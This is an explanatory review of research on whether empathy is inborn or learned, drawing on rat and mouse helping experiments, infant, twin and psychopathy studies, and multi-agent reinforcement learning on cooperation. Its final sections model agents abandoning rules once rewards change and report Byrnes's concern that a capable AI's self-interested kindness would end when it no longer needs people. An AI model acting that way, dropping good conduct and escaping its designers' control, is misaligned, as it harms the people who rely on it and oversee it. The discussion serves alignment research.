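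Poor early care doesn't necessarily reduce helping. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation to Liberate a Trapped Cage-Mate* measured how hard rats would work to free a cagemate. The kind of housing they lived in affected their effort, but separation from their mothers in infancy made no detectable difference.

### Comforting a stressed mouse

Mice groom stressed companions and lick the wounds of injured ones. This can reduce the other mouse's distress or pain, according to *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*. The same paper cites evidence that animals that have received help are more likely to give it, both to the original helper and to others. We would expect this if empathy were learned from self-interest alone in a very social environment, but also if animals had an inborn tendency to return favours.

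*Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* compared mice raised in groups with mice housed alone from weaning, at three weeks old. When tested as adults, the group-raised mice groomed a stressed partner more than a calm one. The isolated mice sniffed the stressed partner as much as the group-raised mice did, but did not groom it more than a calm one.

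Mice seem to need company while growing up to comfort others as adults, but this doesn't show that company teaches them to. Isolation might instead damage an inborn drive, much as Harlow's monkeys often became poor mothers after growing up without real mothers. The isolated mice had already had plenty of warmth and touch during three weeks with their mothers and littermates. Researchers could test whether the mice lacked learning by giving them companions later and seeing whether the grooming returned, and how quickly.

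### Reviving an unconscious mouse

In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice tend anaesthetised companions. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mice that first sniffed and groomed an unresponsive cagemate, then bit at its mouth and pulled out its tongue. More than half pulled the tongue, and they stopped when the other mouse woke, according to Live Science's *Mice administer 'first-aid' to friends*. Pulling the tongue widened the airway, and the unconscious mice recovered somewhat faster. ScienceAlert reports that when researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion removed it in 80 per cent of cases, but companions ignored objects placed in the rectum or genitals.

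None of these mice had met an unconscious mouse before, so they couldn't have learned that reviving a companion would benefit them. *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (Lambert, 2025) quotes study co-author Huizhong Whit Tao, who concludes that the behaviour must be instinctual. But the mice had lived with other mice, and they may have applied a grooming habit learned in ordinary situations to an unfamiliar one. They were also much more likely to respond to mice they knew than to strangers, so experience affected whom they helped.

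Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found similar tongue-pulling in mice with no experience of anaesthesia. But only the females treated strangers differently from cagemates. Their mice also ignored dead companions, whereas Sun and colleagues' mice tried for a time to revive them.

The mice may have been curious, though their interest rose slightly when the researchers repeated the test over five days, instead of wearing off as curiosity should. Peggy Mason, who led the work on trapped rats with Ben-Ami Bartal, told Lambert that curiosity might take longer than that to fade. She also pointed out that if you drop $20 and someone picks it up, that person has benefited but you haven't helped them.

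The motionless mouse's posture is another possible cause. Arakawa (2025) notes in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* that the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the sleeping mice that got little attention lay on their fronts. An open mouth within reach might be enough to trigger grooming, which might then lead to contact with the tongue. Researchers could test this by laying unconscious mice on their fronts and sleeping mice on their backs.

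Brain recordings help only a little in deciding whether the reviving behaviour is inborn or learned. Cells that release oxytocin help to produce it, and Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that activity in the medial amygdala, a region involved in social behaviour, reflects whether another mouse is unresponsive. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) reports that mice become distressed at the sight of an unconscious companion before they start to help. But these circuits are in adult brains, and both learned and inborn behaviours depend on circuits. The parenting cells are better evidence of an inborn drive because they work in females that have never had pups.

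### What experience changes, and how far this applies to people

Experience changes which animals a rat will help, and a rat's own past pain can change which signals frighten it. Company during adolescence affects whether a mouse comforts others at all. But none of these experiments used self-interested rewards to create a tendency to help in animals that lacked one. For example, the white rats already tended to free their companions, and they learned to extend that help to black-and-white strangers.

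A stronger test of the strict account would be to raise some rats so that food arrived whenever a companion was comfortable, and others so that food arrived whenever the companion was distressed. If concern comes entirely from such benefits, the second group should learn to prefer a distressed companion and leave that companion in the tube. If those rats still freed it, something other than food must be making its distress unpleasant to them.

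There is some reason to expect human brains to work similarly. In *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, Keysers and Gazzola (2023) report that shared fear and pain in rodents depend on the cingulate, amygdala and insula, which are also central to human empathy. They add that nobody can know directly what this feels like to a rodent. Mason told KACU she thinks rats are extremely unlikely to have the same conscious experience as people.

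The rodents also faced a much simpler task. The animal in trouble was in the same room or just behind a screen, where the helper could hear, smell or see it. A person can worry about a friend in another country after reading a short message, but she has to work out what the friend feels without any of those signals. Rats in the fostering experiment were weaned at four weeks and tested at two months, so they had far less time to learn from others than a child has. Experiments on rodents can show that mammals may have inborn social drives that experience directs towards particular companions, but during a long childhood humans could also learn concern for others that rats don't have time to learn.

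## What children, twins and psychopathy show

If a child comes to care about others because of the benefits they bring her, her concern should depend on how the people around her have treated her. The three accounts differ on when concern should appear, whether it should depend on the rewards a child has received, and why it might run in families.

| | When concern should appear | Whether it should follow past rewards | How genes could affect it |
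|---|---|---|---|
| Strict learned account | After many benefits from other people's wellbeing | Closely | Through general traits such as fearfulness or speed of learning |
| Minimal-drive account | After some months of touch, smiles and company | Yes, including social rewards such as cuddles | Also through how rewarding touch and company are |
| Innate-concern account | Once the child can recognise feelings in others | Partly, mainly in whom she cares about | Also through the strength of the circuit for concern |

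The age at which concern first appears is less useful as evidence than it looks. A baby who feeds six times a day has had well over a thousand feeds by eight months, which is plenty of chances to learn. Concern would be hard for the strict account to explain only if it appeared in the first few weeks, and the innate-concern account doesn't predict it that early either.

### The first year

Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, but this is doubtful evidence of inborn empathy, since they may have learned to link the sound with their own distress. In one experiment, infants aged one, three, six and nine months all became upset when they heard a recording of a baby in pain, and the older ones reacted no less strongly. If the reaction had begun because they linked crying with their own pain, it might have faded by nine months. But crying may also upset babies because it is a harsh noise.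 To show that babies catch the other baby's distress, researchers have to compare crying with equally unpleasant sounds, and many experiments haven't done this.

The evidence that newborns imitate people has also weakened. In the 1970s, researchers reported that newborns copied an adult who stuck out his tongue. An Australian team later tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks old and found that they stuck out their tongues about as often when the adult did something else. This supports Heyes's view that people learn to match what they see with what they do.

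Some researchers think babies feel concern within months of birth. A team in Israel observed more than 150 infants several times between the ages of three and 18 months, as they watched people in distress. Even the youngest often looked concerned, and few became distressed themselves. But a three-month-old can't say what she feels or go and help, so observers have to judge from her face and voice, and a frown might mean she is puzzled rather than concerned.

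The most famous evidence about infants' social judgement has held up worst when retested. In 2007, researchers at Yale showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 26 of 28 babies chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat the result. Its final analysis covered 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and those who saw the climber chose the helper only about half the time. The paper concludes that the preference is weaker than previously estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist.

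Even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't have shown that babies care about the climber, since a self-interested baby would also benefit from staying close to helpful people. But the original result did suggest that babies evaluate how others treat one another before they have had much chance to learn it, and people who think concern for others is innate can no longer rely on that evidence.

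### Toddlers who help

The evidence that children help others in their second year is much stronger. Researchers in Leipzig had an adult drop a clothes peg and try to reach it without success, or bump into a closed cupboard with his arms full. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he asked for help. They rarely picked up pegs that he had thrown down on purpose.

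These children understood what the adult was trying to do, but they may have helped because joining in was fun. Children find it harder to respond to feelings. In another experiment, 18-month-olds often needed several hints before they brought a blanket to an adult who was cold, while 30-month-olds needed fewer. Both ages found it hardest to give up something of their own. Children would develop in this order if they had to learn what comforts people and come to value it, but also if they were born with concern for others and only gradually understood what others needed.

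Pupil size gives some evidence about what toddlers want, because pupils widen when people are aroused or interested. Two-year-olds' pupils widened as they watched an adult who couldn't reach something he needed. They narrowed about equally when the child gave it to him and when another adult did, and stayed wide when nobody helped. The children seem to have wanted him to get help, whoever gave it, like the girl who is glad that someone has cleared her neighbour's steps. But they may just have disliked seeing a task left unfinished.

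In an experiment with 69 children aged 13 to 18 months, adults encouraged half of them to help and praised them for it. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged children helped twice as often as the others, and they still helped more on several later occasions without encouragement. Encouragement had no effect on the older children. So other people's responses seem to start some helping, as both learned accounts would expect. Praise fits the minimal-drive account better because it brings no food or safety.

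Material rewards reduced helping, the opposite of what the strict account would suggest. The Leipzig researchers gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped, praised others, and gave a third group nothing. After all the rewards stopped, the children who had received toys helped only about half the time, while both other groups helped more than 80 per cent of the time.

The prediction-error rule doesn't explain this. Suppose helping is worth 0.3 to a child and a toy raises that to 0.8. When the toys stop, the value should drift back towards 0.3, so she should be at least as helpful as a child who never got a toy. Instead, the toys seem to have weakened a motive the children already had. Perhaps they came to see helping as something one does for a reward, or were just disappointed. Each group had only about a dozen children, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The origin of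 the existing motive is also unclear, since by 20 months a child has had plenty of time to learn it.

### Twins

Twin studies ask why some people have more empathy than others. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, identical twins will resemble each other more only to the extent that genes matter. A rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, is therefore

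h² = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between non-identical ones.

In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' ratings of their children's empathy correlated 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for non-identical ones. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate that genes account for 66% of the variation in empathy. In the paper's more precise model, genes account for 59%, the environment the twins share for 15%, and everything else, including measurement error, for 27%. For prosocial behaviour, genes account for 45% and the shared environment for none. But the parents rated both twins, and they may have exaggerated how alike identical twins are.

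Combining studies gives lower figures. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* cites a meta-analysis in which genes accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in empathy and the shared environment for almost none. In a later meta-analysis, genes accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in emotional empathy (sharing or responding to feelings) and 27 per cent in cognitive empathy (understanding them). The shared environment had a small effect on cognitive empathy but no clear effect on emotional empathy.

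The difference fits Millidge and Byrnes's shared view that people acquire empathetic simulation through general learning. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, found that identical seven-year-old twins were no more alike than non-identical ones at recognising emotions in faces and voices. How well a child read emotions seemed to depend partly on the family she grew up in. The study had only 59 identical pairs, though, and an earlier study of ten-year-olds found that the ability to recognise facial expressions was substantially heritable.

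Studies that look at DNA directly usually find smaller genetic effects than twin studies because they miss rare variants. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* tested 46,861 customers of the genetics company 23andMe, and the common variants it measured accounted for about 11 per cent of the differences in their questionnaire scores. No single variant reached the study's threshold for significance. Variants linked to higher scores also tended to be linked to a lower likelihood of autism, which suggests that the questionnaire measures ease with people as well as concern for them.

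The small effect of the shared environment is a problem for the strict account. Twins share the same parents, meals and shortages. If children learn concern from how much they benefit when their family is well, those who grow up together should show similar concern even if they differ genetically.

A defender of the self-interest account has two reasonable answers. First, twins in one family may have different experiences. For example, one may share a room with a generous older sister and the other with a selfish one. Second, twin studies mostly include ordinary families, and in nearly all of them a child benefits from getting on with people. If children learn much the same lesson in every household, differences between households can't explain much of the variation in empathy, however important the lesson is.

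Researchers watched how 409 pairs of twins reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be hurt. Between 14 and 36 months of age, genetic effects on their reactions grew and shared environmental effects shrank. Byrnes would expect this, because he thinks parents' influence on personality fades as children come to act on their own inborn rewards. But the shared environment mattered early on, when the learning that the strict account describes would be starting.

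### What heritability leaves open

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes says that a major reason adult personalities are heritable is that people inherit different reward functions, or inborn rules for what is rewarding. An inherited difference in a circuit for concern would be one example. But genes could also make people differ in concern even if no such circuit existed.

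Genes could affect how fast a child learns. Suppose two girls each gain 0.3 whenever their brother is happy, but one has a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.05. After ten occasions, the first values his happiness at about 0.20 and the second at about 0.12. Identical twins would have the same learning rate, so they would end up more alike than other sisters, even though neither was born caring how her brother feels.

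Genes can also work through temperament or the body. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that someone genetically likely to be small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be anxious without inheriting anxiety itself. She also has more to lose if her protectors fall ill, so she might learn to care more about them.

A child's inherited character also affects how others treat her. A cheerful baby probably gets more cuddles, and if identical twins are equally cheerful, a twin study counts the effects of those cuddles as genetic. A study of adopted children between 18 and 54 months found that callous behaviour and harsh parenting each led to more of the other.

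Low heritability wouldn't rule out an inborn drive either. Genes build hands with five fingers, but most people with fewer have lost some in accidents, so differences in finger count are only slightly heritable. Similarly, if everyone had the same circuit for concern, genes would explain none of the differences between people in how strongly it worked.

### Three readings of psychopathy

People with psychopathy typically have little guilt or concern for others and often behave impulsively. Psychologists use the term callous-unemotional traits for a similar pattern in children, which includes low empathy, a lack of guilt and shallow emotions. Many people with psychopathy understand others well enough to manipulate them, so psychopathy may show what happens when someone develops empathetic simulation but not concern.

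In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*, the reader who proposed the social-environment idea says he or she thinks psychopathy supports it. The reader argues that people with psychopathy have often learned antisocial behaviour in abusive homes, where being nice didn't benefit them, and that many of them behave well in stable surroundings with strong social feedback.

In that thread, Byrnes says he thinks a small fraction of people lack the innate drive to do what looks good to people they respect. He thinks most people experience this drive simply as wanting to do the right thing. In his later theory, the same circuit produces both this drive and compassion, so someone whose circuit hardly worked would lack both.

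Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that psychopathy is really a fault in the reward model rather than a lack of empathy. He points to its other features, such as blunted emotions, risk-taking, an underactive or abnormal amygdala, and trouble learning from punishment. If people with psychopathy haven't learned properly how bad their own pain is, they have little aversion to extend to other people's pain.

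Good behaviour in a stable setting doesn't help us choose between these readings. Barnett notes that even a psychopath usually gains nothing by hurting people in a peaceful, prosperous society. So a man with no concern for others may be polite at work to keep his job. To support the reader's view, we would need to see him come to care about his colleagues and keep helping one who could no longer help him.

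Twin studies suggest that callousness is more heritable than empathy in general. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages seven, nine, 12 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5 per cent of the differences in children's starting level and 43.6 per cent of the differences in how they changed. The review *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* reports heritability estimates of 42 to 68 per cent from earlier research. These figures make abuse unlikely to be the main explanation for callousness in most children. But genes could act through the same indirect routes here, and one of them, fearlessness, is important.

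### Children raised by other parents

Parents who lack warmth may pass on both their genes and their way of treating people. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, studied 550 adolescent twins and found that callous parents tended to be harsher and less warm, and that their children tended to be more callous. It is hard to tell whether genes or parenting made these children more callous.

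Adoption studies can help separate the effects of genes from those of parenting. An American project followed 561 adopted children, most of whom went home with their adoptive parents within days of birth. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers for three minutes as they got their child to tidy up, and counted remarks such as "good job". Adoptive mothers then rated how callously the children behaved at 27 months.

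Adopted children whose birth mothers reported more severe antisocial behaviour of their own were somewhat more callous, although those mothers hadn't raised them. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were somewhat less callous, even after the researchers allowed for how callous the children had been at 18 months. When adoptive mothers gave little praise, children's callousness rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the birth mother's antisocial behaviour, but there was almost no relationship when adoptive mothers gave a lot of praise.

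The first result counts against the reader's claim as a general explanation, because these children seem to have inherited a tendency towards callousness and most went to comfortable homes. Conditions in the womb may also have affected them, but the researchers allowed for known complications of pregnancy and birth. The result for praise supports the reader's broader idea that social feedback matters, although it again fits the minimal-drive account better than the strict one. Both effects were small, and few of the children had serious problems.

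A second analysis of the same families, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), looked at what the children had inherited. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months, and positive parenting by adoptive mothers weakened this pathway. Birth mothers who were less affectionate and sociable also had more callous children, but the children's own levels of affection at 18 months did not explain this link.

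Fearlessness isn't a social drive, so this is a case of genes affecting concern indirectly. It fits all three readings to some extent. A fearless child learns less from punishment, as Millidge would expect. In Byrnes's circuit, she would respond to other people with less arousal, so their feelings would affect her less. On the strict account, she has less reason to care about her protectors if she doesn't feel she needs protection. The result for unaffectionate birth mothers fits Byrnes's idea of a missing social motive better, but the children's behaviour doesn't show how it reached them.

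Identical twins offer another way to isolate the effect of upbringing, since a difference between them can't come from their genes. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) found in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* that the twin whom parents treated more harshly or less warmly tended to be more callous. An earlier study of the same kind found little evidence that harsh parenting mattered. Even if the link is real, parenting may not be the cause, because a twin who is already a little more callous after an illness or a difficult birth might provoke the harsher treatment.

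Research on crime also finds effects of both the biological and the adoptive family. According to *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a study of 18,070 adoptees found that having a biological parent or sibling with a criminal record multiplied the odds of a conviction by 1.5, even though the adoptee had never lived with that relative. A criminal record in the adoptive family multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.4. But people break the law for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with a lack of concern for others.

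Researchers often distinguish a calm, fearless kind of psychopathy from an anxious kind, and people with the anxious kind are more likely to have suffered abuse as children. Abuse may therefore explain many cases of the anxious kind but not the calm kind.

### Learning from punishment

On Millidge's reading, a faulty reward model should cause problems even when nobody else is involved, which researchers can test without knowing anyone's family history. Psychologists have found such problems since the 1950s, when psychopathic prisoners were worse than others at learning to avoid responses that brought an electric shock. In a later experiment, men saw pictures of faces, some of which were followed by painful pressure. The ten psychopathic men could say which faces meant pain, but unlike the other men, they didn't start to sweat when those faces appeared.

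These men had learned the facts, but their bodies hardly reacted to them. The result supports Millidge's claim that a system centred on the amygdala predicts bodily reactions. It is less informative about the reward model that shapes plans, from which he derives prosocial concern.

In one card game, players win money on most of the early cards and then lose more and more often. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing for too long and lost more money than other prisoners. But when the game made everyone wait five seconds after each card and look at the result, the psychopathic prisoners stopped about as sensibly as the others. They could evidently learn from losing when made to pay attention to it, which is hard to explain if their reward models simply work badly.

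The same seems to be true of other people's pain. Researchers in the Netherlands showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of one hand slapping or caressing another. Brain areas that respond when a person is touched or feels an emotion reacted less in these men than in others. When the researchers asked the men to try to empathize with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared.

So these men could represent what others felt but didn't usually do so unprompted. This fits quite well with Byrnes's theory, which requires an inborn reflex that shifts attention to other people before any compassion can occur. But a defender of the strict account could say that someone who has never benefited from paying attention to others' feelings has no reason to do it until an experimenter asks. The brain responses also don't show that the men wanted to help, and none of them had to give anything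 up for the person in the film.

People with damaged amygdalas provide another test of Millidge's reading. One well-known patient lost almost all of both amygdalas to a rare disease. She feels very little fear and has trouble learning to fear things that have hurt her, yet researchers describe her as friendly and not psychopathic. The disease probably did most of its damage in later childhood, so she may already have learned to care about people by then. Her case suggests that adults can feel concern without a working amygdala, but it leaves open whether young children can develop concern without one.

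### Children raised in institutions

Children who grow up with hardly any individual care are the most extreme test of what upbringing contributes. Less severe differences in care point the same way as the research on praise. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* cites a study in which mothers' warmth and responsiveness to their babies' signals each predicted less callousness at ages two and a half to five. In *Charting the trajectories of adopted children's emotional and behavioral problems*, adopted children with warmer parents had about 0.6 of a standard deviation fewer behaviour problems. In *Facial emotion recognition in adopted children*, those with warmer adoptive parents were less likely to mistake other expressions for anger. A child who mistakes sadness or fear for anger will have trouble responding kindly, even if she cares a lot.

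When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions. Many spent most of the day in their cots. Staff worked in shifts, looked after a dozen or more children at once and often fed them on a timetable, whether they were crying or not.

Researchers in Britain followed 165 Romanian children whom British families had adopted before the age of three and a half. Those who had spent less than six months in institutions later did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to be inattentive and overactive, to have autism-like difficulties and to be unusually ready to approach strangers. Many caught up intellectually by early adulthood, but the other problems often remained. About a fifth of the children who had stayed longer had no such problems at any age.

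These children had had little chance to learn that people were rewarding, so their friendliness towards strangers suggests that an inborn drive for company survived. But they may also have learned that, with ever-changing staff, it helped to approach whoever was there. Either way, wanting someone's attention doesn't mean caring how they feel.

A trial in Bucharest gives better evidence of cause and effect. Starting in 2001, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 children living in institutions, aged six to 31 months, to foster families that the project trained and supported. Romania had almost no foster care at the time, so the other children would probably have stayed in institutions anyway, and the researchers didn't prevent anyone from leaving. The foster children became more securely attached to their carers, though on average they didn't catch up completely with children who had always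 lived in families.

At about 12 years old, children who had lived in institutions were more callous than those who never had. Of the boys who had lived in institutions, those randomly assigned to foster care were less callous than those who weren't, but girls showed no such difference. Because the assignment was random, inherited differences are unlikely to explain the result for boys. Early care can therefore change how callous a boy becomes, but the groups were small and the effect appeared in only one sex, so the finding needs to be replicated.

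The researchers also found that the boys benefited from how their foster parents responded when a child was distressed, and not from how they responded at other times. The strict account has trouble explaining this, because a boy whose foster mother comes whenever he cries has little selfish reason to care about her mood. On the minimal-drive account, he could have learned from being held and calmed. But an inborn circuit for concern might also need this kind of care to develop, and the trial can't distinguish between these two explanations.

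## Artificial agents rewarded only for themselves

A programmer can reward an artificial agent only for getting food and staying safe, whereas nobody can raise a child that way. To test the strict learned account fully, researchers would make such agents depend on one another and wait until they had learned to help. They would then remove the helper's benefit from helping and let the agents keep learning. Many experiments get as far as cooperation, but hardly any go on to remove that benefit.

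### Learning to defect

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A typical version has these payoffs:

| | My partner cooperates | My partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 1 for each of us | −1 for me, 2 for my partner |
| I defect | 2 for me, −1 for my partner | 0 for each of us |

Whatever my partner does, I get one more point by defecting, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. If we play many rounds, I can make cooperation serve my partner's interests by copying its last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

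Self-interested learners rarely find tit-for-tat unaided. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to 1996, when Sandholm and Crites found that small neural networks tended to end up always defecting. Foerster and colleagues found the same in 2018 with a newer learning method. Agents like these treat their partner as a fixed part of the surroundings, so they take into account the extra point they gain by defecting but not how defecting affects what their partner learns. When Foerster's team had each agent work out how its moves would change what its partner learned, the agents arrived at tit-for-tat while still maximising only their own points.

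Other researchers changed the reward instead. Hughes and colleagues gave agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. For two players, the reward becomes

own points − e × (points behind) − g × (points ahead)

where e is the strength of envy and g the strength of guilt. If I defect against a cooperator, I finish three points ahead, so defecting is worth 2 − 3g. Cooperating is worth 1, so it is the better choice once g is above a third. But cooperating with a defector is now worth −1 − 3e, which is even worse than before. Guilt can therefore keep cooperation going, but it gives two defectors no reason to start.

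*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in its version of the game and that the method needs careful tuning. Inequity aversion also isn't concern for the partner, because an agent with the lower score gains from anything that lowers its partner's score.

An altruistic reward has a more direct effect. In the game *Cleanup*, players collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that pairs of agents contributed more as the researchers lowered the weight on selfishness from 0.9 to 0.1. These agents valued each other's rewards because the researchers had programmed them to, so the result can't show whether selfish rewards would have produced the same behavior.

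Altmann and colleagues also tested agents that learn to reward one another for cooperating. These agents cooperated well until the researchers changed the size of the payoffs, even though the relative temptation to defect had not increased. Cooperation survived such changes under the team's own method, in which agents adjust each other's rewards according to the difference between them. But mutual cooperation brought higher rewards than mutual defection in every version, so the experiments don't show what happens when it no longer does.

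### Selfish agents that cooperate

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds, through mathematical analysis, that selfish learners can come to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. Suppose a point in the next round is worth γ points now, and my partner plays tit-for-tat. If I defect from now on, I get 2 points and then nothing, whereas if I keep cooperating, I get 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Cooperating is therefore better if γ is above a half. If I know that a round is the last, I have no selfish reason to cooperate in it.

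*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the very social environment in the question. Its agents played 100-round games with the payoffs in the table. Half of each agent's games were against another learner. The rest were against simple programs, each with its own fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer this from its moves. The agents learned to cooperate with one another.

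The agents came to cooperate through extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game can be exploited. Suppose my partner will keep cooperating as long as that earns it more than mutual defection. If I defect in one round out of four, I average 1.25 points and my partner averages 0.5, which is still more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to take the larger share. When two extortioners met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both did. With one of the two learning methods, though, such pairs sometimes returned to mutual defection.

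The mixture of partners was essential. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers removed the simple programs or told the agents whom they were facing. The reader thought that living in varied communities gives people a more general morality. Variety mattered here too, but it taught the agents to tell partners apart. Partway through training, they mostly defected against programs that didn't answer cooperation with cooperation. Weis and colleagues never removed the payoff after training, but cooperating with these programs already brought nothing in return, so the agents' defection shows that they cooperated for profit rather than out of concern.

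*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that learn only from their own rewards. They cooperate with a partner that cooperates, but if it stops, they switch to a strategy that works against it. A girl who behaved like this would turn on her brother if he became too ill to share his food.

### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave their agents something closer to a body. Each agent has an energy level, and its reward is the amount by which its need for energy falls. In the simplest experiment, only one agent has access to food. At each step it can eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing but get hungry. The researchers varied whether the agent could observe its partner's energy, and whether its own need was coupled to its partner's:

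need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

| Observes partner's energy | Need coupled to partner's | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hardly ever passed food |
| Yes | No | Hardly ever passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was hungry |

A coupled agent reduces its need by about 2.9 when it relieves its own hunger and by about 1.5 when it relieves its partner's, so it has reason to feed itself first and its partner second. Observing a partner's hunger made no difference unless that hunger also counted as the agent's own, which supports Byrnes's distinction between empathetic simulation and concern.

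Coupling an agent's reward to its partner's hunger gives the agent an innate social drive, because the reward changes with that hunger even when the agent's own body stays the same. The agents without this coupling were rewarded only for themselves, and they never learned to help. But their partner could do nothing for them, so they had no social environment to learn from.

Another experiment comes closer to a fair test. Two agents move around a field, and either can collect food, eat it or give it to the other. At each step, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until its partner feeds it. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help, although each would eventually need help itself.

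This seems to count against the strict account, but the agents were short-sighted. They discounted rewards by 1 per cent per step, and each could expect an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so a future rescue was worth on average about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. An agent also gained nothing from rescuing its partner unless the partner had already learned to return the favour. A defender of the strict account could ask for a repeat with more patient agents and more frequent accidents.

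Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could learn to read its partner's need. Each agent displayed an expression that depended on its energy. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same inference to its partner. In a task that required carrying food along a corridor, runs with a coupled agent that had learned to read expressions lasted 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 without coupling.

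This resembles Byrnes's proposed circuit, except that the agent could observe its own expressions, whereas an infant can't see her own face.

### Switching the coupling off

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller version in which the agent plans ahead but doesn't learn to help. It chooses the action that it predicts will leave it in the best state. In a one-step task, the agent has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner's energy is 0.20. Without coupling, the agent eats the food and ends at 0.79, with its partner at 0.19. If the partner's distress counts at least 0.91 times as much as the agent's own, the agent gives the food away and ends at 0.54, with its partner at 0.44.

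In a longer task, a coupled agent fetched food, carried it down a corridor and passed it to its partner. When Sanyal switched the coupling off, or fed it false information about the partner's energy, the agent stopped helping. But when living and moving took more energy, no strength of coupling that Sanyal tried led to a rescue.

Since the partner never gave anything back, a coupled agent's helping can't depend on getting something in return. Switching off the coupling removes the drive, and Sanyal points out that the coupling was the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choices. The result therefore follows from the design and doesn't rule out other ways. Neither set of experiments gave the agents a way to stop noticing their partner, like the dark room that some rats could retreat to, so we can't say whether a coupled agent with that option would help its partner or avoid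 it.

### When good conduct stops paying

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers what happens when the reward for good behaviour ends. In its mathematical model, an agent often has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One kind of agent counts how often each choice has been rewarded and makes each in roughly that proportion. People first reward this agent for following the rule, and it then moves to a setting that rewards only the task.

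Suppose people have rewarded an agent 100 times for following the rule and never for doing the task. After n rewards for the task, the agent follows the rule in 100/(100 + n) of cases. After ten, it breaks the rule about one time in eleven. Its rule-following falls to half after 100 task rewards, or after 200 if its earlier training had been twice as long. An agent that mostly remembers recent events changes much faster. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, ten task-only rewards would cut its rule-following to 35 per cent, however long people had trained it.

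The counting agent learns fast at first and slowly later. Under the strict account, concern would have to be learned in this pattern to last into old age. If a boy benefited from his father's wellbeing every day for 18 years and his brain gave every day equal weight, another 18 years without benefit would only halve the value he placed on it. So a general way of learning could in principle preserve a childhood value for decades. But the same brain would be just as slow to drop a childhood bedtime. Brennan and colleagues also model how agents behave, rather than whether they care about others.

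### An AI that doesn't need people

In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes strongly doubts that kindness based on self-interest is enough to make a very capable AI safe. He expects such kindness to stop when circumstances change, and a capable AI could change them itself. He also thinks that no training environment can make up for a bad enough reward function, and that an AI that keeps learning will end up in the real world, where its designers can't control what it learns.

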